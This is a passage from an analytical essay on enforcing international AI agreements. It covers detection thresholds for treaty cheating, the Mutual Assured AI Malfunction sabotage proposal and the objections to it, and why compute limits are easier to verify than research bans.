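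The simplest sanction is for the other side to stop complying too. *Agreements Have a Clock* models a pause between two countries in which each gets 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats undetected gets 3.2. Cheating therefore gains a country 0.7 if it is undetected and loses it 1.5 if it is detected, so by the formula, deterrence requires a detection probability of 32%. The threat is credible because a country that discovers cheating gets 1.0 by racing and only 0.6 by waiting.

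At that level of detection, however, 68% of attempted violations would succeed, so the treaty depends on governments not attempting them. Cutting the success rate to 10% would take six times as much monitoring, which in the model would cost each country more than three times what it gains from the pause.

The amount of monitoring needed also rises during the pause. The model assumes that both countries keep building data centres, with computing power doubling every six months, so a secret programme launched later catches up faster. The time available to respond falls from 12 months at the start to 5.7 months after two years. After about 19 months, deterrence costs more than either country is willing to pay. Halving the cost of monitoring delays that point to about 32 months, while doubling it means the pause can never begin.

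These dates depend on invented payoffs. The model includes the money spent on monitoring but not the risk of exposing secrets, which worried Coe and Vaynman, and it assumes that inspectors never make false accusations. The predicted trend is still convincing, however: a treaty that limits training runs but lets stocks of chips grow will get harder to enforce, even if everyone obeys it.

### Deterrence by sabotage

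*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a deterrent that would not need a treaty at first. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), each great power threatens to sabotage any rival project that might give the rival lasting dominance. The attacks would begin with covert sabotage and could escalate to open cyberattacks, then to strikes on data centres, and finally to attacks on targets unrelated to AI. The threat is meant to make states avoid the most dangerous projects and accept inspections.

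The inspection formula shows that this plan may need sabotage to succeed almost every time. If sabotage only destroys the project, the violator loses what it hoped to gain and the money it has spent. If that money equals half the gain, sabotage must have at least a 67% chance of success to deter the violator. If the money is trivial next to world dominance, the chance must be close to 100%. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND similarly object that a state loses its programme whether it gives in or gets attacked, so it may as well try. Threatening other targets would raise F, but at a much greater risk of war.

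Sabotage may also fail to stop a project. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that developers can restore a saved copy of a model, and that the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran probably hit only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Losing 11% of a project's chips would stretch a 90-day training run to 101 days. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that large data centres are too big and hot to bury easily, and that states could block the supply of AI hardware for months or years. They add that a rival would have to spend heavily on protection even if no attack came. This is a good case that threats can slow a rival, but the plan is meant to do more than slow the race.

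#### Whether rivals can see the danger coming

A state can attack in time only if it knows what its rival is doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that chips and data centres are poor guides to progress, because a new algorithm can matter as much. It cites the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which surprised senior American officials in January 2025. Espionage could reveal some of the progress that chips and data centres don't, but a spy who can measure a rival's progress can also steal its methods, so the rival has good reason to treat spying as hostile.

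High stakes make mistaken attacks more likely. Suppose a government would lose 20 times as much from a rival's dominance as from attacking to prevent it. Attacking is then worthwhile once the chance of imminent dominance exceeds 5%, but a government that attacked at that point would be wrong 19 times out of 20. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) concludes that a sabotage regime can be stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can disrupt it.

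#### Where to draw the line

Hendrycks gives fully automated AI research as an example of a red line, because thousands of AI systems designing their successors could produce superintelligence. MIRI objects that this red line leaves very little time to respond, and that a state could approach it in steps too small to justify an attack. States would also need inspections to know when to attack, but could not get those inspections without the threat of attack.

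Hendrycks and Khoja think that automated research would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need precise lines. The United States has never specified which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has taken down the grid. But everyone would notice a national blackout, whereas the automation of AI research is gradual and no outsider could tell exactly when it was complete, which weakens the comparison.

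#### Whether threats would lead to war

Rehman and colleagues also fear that a state might attack too early because of poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this danger comes from the race, and that agreed escalation steps, regular talks and inspections would reduce it. They are right that governments would consider sabotage even if nobody had named the strategy. Their strongest point is that threats could lead to verification, which rivals are unlikely to accept without pressure. But the plan would then be a way to reach a treaty, and it would depend on the same inspections as the treaty.

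Two of Rehman's co-authors, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, would rather make attacks less tempting. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the AI industry more resilient, so that neither side expects to gain much from a first strike. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint. Resilience also makes a treaty harder to enforce, because data centres that can survive an attack are harder to shut down if their owner cheats.

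### Whether restraint can serve a state's interests

Koonin doubts that a treaty limiting AI can work, because countries keep agreements only when the burden is small. He cites the climate agreements, whose signatories missed targets, revised them or withdrew. An AI treaty would be harder still to uphold, since AI brings military power as well as wealth. He expects democracies to comply openly and authoritarian states to comply only if they want to, so the treaty would restrain the wrong countries. He also thinks that doctors, farmers and other people who benefit from AI would press their governments to abandon the treaty.

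The best answer to the objection that states follow their own interests is that both sides are better off stopping if racing greatly raises the chance of a catastrophe that would hit them both. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the chance of catastrophe is 40% if both countries race and 10% if both pause. That difference accounts for 0.9 of the 1.5 that each country gains from the agreement, and lower spending accounts for the rest. The climate treaties are also a poor comparison in one respect, because they have nearly 200 parties, while an AI agreement could begin with two countries that can watch each other closely.

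The answer depends on leaders believing in the danger. Suppose they put the chance of catastrophe at 10% whether their countries race or not. With the model's other numbers unchanged, a country gains 1.2 from a hidden violation and loses only 0.6 if it is exposed, so the chance of detection needed to deter it rises from 32% to 67%. The most that either country would pay for monitoring falls from 1.5 to 0.6. A government that doubts the risk is therefore harder to deter and less willing to pay for inspections. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that in mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt.

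Even governments that accept the danger would be tempted to cheat, and in the model a race is still possible. Verification can reduce the temptation. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that verification makes it harder for a cheating state to build a large lead before others respond, so the state gains less by cheating. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which calls the race to superintelligence self-defeating, suggests that such checks could support trust between rational states without a standing threat of military force. Koonin's objection about authoritarian states is therefore much weaker for large data centres, which other governments can find, than for research, where he is probably right.

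### Which violations justify a response

A breach of a compute limit gives other states much clearer grounds to act than a breach of a research ban. Inspectors can count the chips in an undeclared building and show the result to governments that trust neither side. They don't have to prove what the chips were doing, because the draft treaty makes an undeclared cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents a violation in itself. The response can also end at a definite point, when the violator hands over the chips or moves them to a monitored site. MIRI likewise recommends moving the red lines back to chip production and large concentrations of computing power.

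The size of a violation still matters. A government could plausibly blame a private owner for 80 hidden chips, but not for 80,000. Few countries would risk a trade war over 80 chips, even though that many are enough to reach the draft's cap in a year.

Evidence of forbidden research will usually come from an informant or stolen code. Publishing it could expose the informant and spread the method, but if it is kept secret, other governments have to take the accusation on trust. The accused state can say that the work was lawful or that a rogue scientist did it. Even if the state admits the violation, its researchers will still know the method.

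Weaker evidence also limits how severe the sanction can be. Suppose that evidence about chips leads governments to punish an innocent state 1% of the time, and evidence about research does so 10% of the time. A sanction of 9 for hidden chips then gives an honest member the same expected loss as a sanction of 0.9 for forbidden research. The larger sanction deters cheating if the chance of detection is at least 10%. The smaller one requires a 53% chance, even though forbidden research is much harder to detect than hidden chips. Governments would do better to treat signs of forbidden research as a reason to inspect a country's data centres, and save their heaviest sanctions for violations they find there.
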